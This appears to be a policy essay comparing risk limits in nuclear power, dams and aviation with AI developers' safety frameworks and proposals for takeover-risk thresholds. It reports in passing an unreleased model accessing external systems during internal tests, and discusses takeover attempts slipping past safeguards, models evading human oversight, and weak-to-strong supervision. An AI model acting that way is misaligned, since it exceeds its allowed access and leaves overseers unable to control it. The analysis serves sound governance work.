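*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, compares how governments manage risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In these fields, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. A nuclear operator needs a licence to build or run a plant, and the regulator can withdraw it. All companies of the same type in a country follow the same rules.

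The paper slightly overstates how firm some of the numbers are. It says American operators must demonstrate a core damage frequency of one in 10,000, but the NRC treated that figure as an objective subordinate to its health goals. This hardly affects the paper's main finding, since a reactor needs a licence in any case.

AI reverses this arrangement, according to Behrens and Özcan. The companies decide what risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and government institutes test a model only if its developer lets them. Their account of company policies dates from October 2024. Some governments have since passed laws that refer to those policies, but the companies still write them.

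A government could start setting a limit for AI by copying one from another field. Most regulators seem to have set their limits by copying, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, so the comparison that critics make with AI resembles existing practice. But the government would have to decide which field to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that authorities consider acceptable ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Koessler and her co-authors suspect that AI's benefits are too unlike those of other industries for copying to work, and that regulators may have to weigh costs and benefits directly.

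### Capability thresholds

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards. For example, a company might promise to tighten security once a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company policies like these in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their purpose as keeping risk at an acceptable level.

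A model's abilities are much easier to test than the risk it poses. An evaluator can check whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions but can't observe the yearly probability that someone will use them to kill people. That probability also depends on how many people want to, whether they can access the model, and how well prepared society is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect these other factors.

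Companies can also respond differently to the same ability. Under the policies that Behrens and Özcan examined, Anthropic would have had to stop developing a model that could help a science student create a pathogen, while OpenAI promised only not to deploy it. Neither policy gave a probability of harm, so an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic was too strict or OpenAI too lax.

### How much risk the developers say they would accept

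In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention a practice, and 100% meant it met the highest standard. One researcher gave each initial score and two others reviewed it.

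Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting their competitors' best practices.

The companies scored worse on stating an acceptable level of risk. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated both a severity of harm and the probability of it that it would accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what probability of such harm would be too high. For misuse, xAI gives figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it gives no comparable figures for loss of control. Of Google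 DeepMind's thresholds, those for misaligned AI are the most relevant to takeover, but the company calls them exploratory and attaches no acceptance criteria to them.

These scores measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, because other industries took decades to develop the practices behind it. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, so that ranking deserves some caution. But the finding about probabilities depends very little on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

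California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines make the framework's promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to keep those promises vague, since a precise limit is easier to break.

### Recent policies in America and Europe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment had the form of a risk limit but did not give a number for the acceptable level.

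Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on every leading developer and one that slowed down alone would fall behind. The new version recommends safeguards for the whole industry, separately sets out what Anthropic plans to do itself, and drops the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining this change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not done when they weakened parts of their frameworks.

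Anthropic also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports should be candid about a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's list of changes records that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, has been able to request an outside review of the reports. The reports could help a regulator compare Anthropic's risk with a limit, but they do not replace the limit.

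OpenAI's statement of 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calls for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. Such a law would apply to every American developer, which would partly answer Anthropic's worry about slowing down alone. But legislators would still have to decide how dangerous a capability must be before it triggers a requirement, and they could not do that consistently without some idea of acceptable risk.

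The same gap affects safety cases, which several developers now use for particular risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nobody can judge whether such an argument succeeds until its author knows what "acceptably" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that the method was designed for mature technologies, and that a safety case for AI could create false confidence because it cannot rule out unknown dangers.

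The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must apply criteria for accepting risk and leave a safety margin, in case a model improves after testing, the tests miss some of its abilities, or someone gets round the safeguards. However, the Code does not set the acceptable level itself, and it lets developers express a risk in words, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. So a company could comply without giving a probability to compare with the limits for dams or reactors.

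### Proposals for a limit

Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies choose a risk limit first and use it to help set their capability thresholds. As an invented example, suppose the limit for takeover is 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts think that a model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting a takeover in a given year, and that safeguards would miss 1 attempt in 10.

- If a missed attempt would succeed one time in 1,000, the risk is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or one in a million a year. This is well within the limit.
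- If a more capable model would succeed one time in 10, the risk is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 a year. This is exactly at the limit.

The company would therefore set its capability threshold below the level of the second model. To exceed that threshold with a tenfold safety margin, it would need safeguards that missed only one attempt in 100.

At present, all three inputs would be little more than guesses, so Koessler and her co-authors want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the project. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

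Their best argument for choosing a limit early is that a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. But an early limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest using outside assessors and giving each one only part of the calculation. Someone who estimates only how often safeguards fail would find it harder to steer the total below the limit.

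In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Stuart Russell calls on governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Separate limits for a large fraud and for extinction make sense, much as the FAA has separate limits for failures of different severity. The regulator would also need to limit the total risk, because a system could meet ten separate limits and still be too dangerous overall. American rocket regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million per launch for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

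Russell doubts that governments will act in time. He told NDTV that one chief executive thought a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, because it would make governments regulate. There is some precedent in dam safety, where Congress passed a law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to start by calculating the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. His own estimate is 90%. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he says that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

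That 90% assumes that someone builds AI far more capable than people and tries to control it by having weaker AI systems, which people already trust, supervise stronger ones. Tegmark and his students modelled this supervision as a contest that the supervisor loses more often as the gap in ability grows. The figure could be far too high if developers found a better method of control, or if real supervision worked differently from the model. It is therefore a reason to worry about this plan, but a poor estimate of the overall risk to humanity.

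The name is also a little misleading. Compton's three in a million was supposedly the highest risk he would accept, whereas Tegmark's constant is an estimate of the actual risk. A company that calculated a 5% chance of losing control would still need to say whether 5% was too high.

### AI Now's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, worries that the search for new AI limits is weakening established ones. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, she and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods with loosely defined alternatives. They argue that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has helped justify using AI that would not meet the usual standards in military systems and critical infrastructure. They think AI in these systems should meet the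 same limits as everything else in them.

This is convincing for AI inside a regulated system. If an operator wanted a language model to decide when to shut down a reactor, the regulator could apply the existing nuclear standards and would not need an estimate of takeover risk. But there is no established limit on takeover risk for a new one to weaken. Many people who worry about takeover also want much stricter regulation, so that worry does not have to lead to lower standards.

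The companies' frameworks partly support Khlaaf and West's complaint. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed several precise definitions and now allows itself to consider whether a model adds much risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that if every company measures its risk against the others, total risk can rise gradually without any company exceeding a threshold.

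### When an estimate exceeds the limit

Suppose a regulator adopts HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, and an AI system's estimated risk exceeds it. The regulator could stop the project, let it continue with interim measures, or ask for more evidence. The best choice depends mainly on how far the estimate exceeds the limit and whether people are exposed to the risk in the meantime.

More evidence is most useful when the estimated risk is close to the limit. If the estimate is 1 in 3,000 a year but could easily be ten times too high or too low, further tests might well change the decision. Keeping the system in use during a month of testing would expose each person to a risk of about 1 in 36,000, roughly a quarter of the yearly limit. At 1% a year, close to Evan Hubinger's estimate when spread over a decade, people would reach the yearly limit in about four days. Evidence is still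 worth collecting at that level, but only while the system is shut down.

Interim measures suit systems that people already use. A developer can restrict who has access to a model, remove its ability to act on other computers, or monitor it more closely. Like lowering the reservoir behind an unsafe dam, these measures reduce the danger and some of the benefit while engineers work on a permanent repair. They depend on the developer keeping control of the model, as it does when the model runs only on its own servers. A developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

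Stopping is easiest before a system exists. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening its safeguards during the pause. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on 28 August. A pause like this is much more useful if the company says in advance what must improve before it resumes.

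A regulator who accepted Hubinger's estimate could combine these responses. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, so the regulator could let people keep using them under supervision, but require much stronger evidence before developers build the systems Hubinger worries about.

The regulator would also have to act before a model was ready for release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some of this internal use where it addresses the risk that a model evades human oversight. A model that did so could begin a takeover before the public had access to it.

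### A new plant or an existing dam

Regulators are stricter with new plants than with old dams, so the response also depends on which of the two AI resembles. Superintelligence looks like a new plant because nobody has built it. Refusing permission would not take away anything people already rely on, whereas closing an old dam might leave a town without water. Large training runs also need a lot of computing power, which regulators can measure early. The EU already uses this measure to identify models that need closer scrutiny. A government could therefore require a licence before a run started, and expect the developer to prove that the result would be safe.

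There are also good reasons to compare AI to an existing dam. Developers have already published much of the necessary research, hundreds of millions of people use the products, and several companies in different countries could continue if one stopped. Refusing a licence to one AI developer might lead a rival to build a more dangerous system, which doesn't normally happen when a reactor is refused a licence. Anthropic's new policy reflects this view. If AI is like an existing dam, the danger is already present and people can only manage it.

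However, the Australian committee on large dams (ANCOLD) applies its stricter limits to major enlargements of existing dams as well as to new dams. Present AI models seem comparable to existing dams, and training a much more capable model seems comparable to a major enlargement. The widespread use of today's chatbots is therefore a weak argument for a looser limit on superintelligence.

The comparison also depends on who is deciding. A group of governments that could stop every major developer would be like a licensing authority. A single company that cannot influence its competitors is more like an engineer asked to make somebody else's dam safer. The company may be right to work on reducing the risk, but doing so gives it no authority to declare the remaining risk acceptable.

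### A plan that cuts the risk from 40% to 20%

Suppose a researcher writes a minimal safety plan for a developer with little time, and the plan lowers the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years from 40% to 20%. Suppose also that a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| Measure | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within ten years | 40% | 20% |
| Extinction within ten years | 20% | 10% |
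| Expected deaths over ten years | 1.6 billion | 820 million |
| Extinction risk compared with HSE's individual limit | 220 times | 105 times |
| Extinction risk compared with Compton's limit | 67,000 times | 33,000 times |

The plan would prevent enough expected deaths to be among the most valuable safety measures ever proposed, but the remaining risk would still exceed all seven limits compared earlier. Meeting HSE's limit would require halving the risk seven more times, and meeting Compton's would require halving it 16 more times.

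The plan would also fail the test of ALARP, the duty to take every reasonably practicable measure. HSE does not let an operator use costs to excuse an intolerable risk, but even a developer who could weigh costs against benefits would have to do much more than the minimum. Lowering the chance of extinction by a further tenth of a percentage point would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths. At HSE's value of £1.34 million for each death prevented, that would justify spending about £11 trillion, which is more than almost any safety measure would cost.

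The plan could even raise the risk by encouraging a developer to go ahead with a project it might otherwise have abandoned. If the developer had only a 40% chance of going ahead without the plan, and the plan persuades it to do so, the risk of takeover rises from 16% to 20%.

The researcher can reduce this danger by presenting the plan as an interim measure. Owners of unsafe dams may take interim measures that leave the risk above the limit, but they are expected to make a permanent repair later, sometimes by a deadline. For AI, the researcher would prominently publish the remaining 20% risk, describe it as intolerable, and say what the developer would have to do next and by when. A developer that adopted the plan without those conditions could truthfully say that it had halved the risk, but not that the risk was now acceptable.
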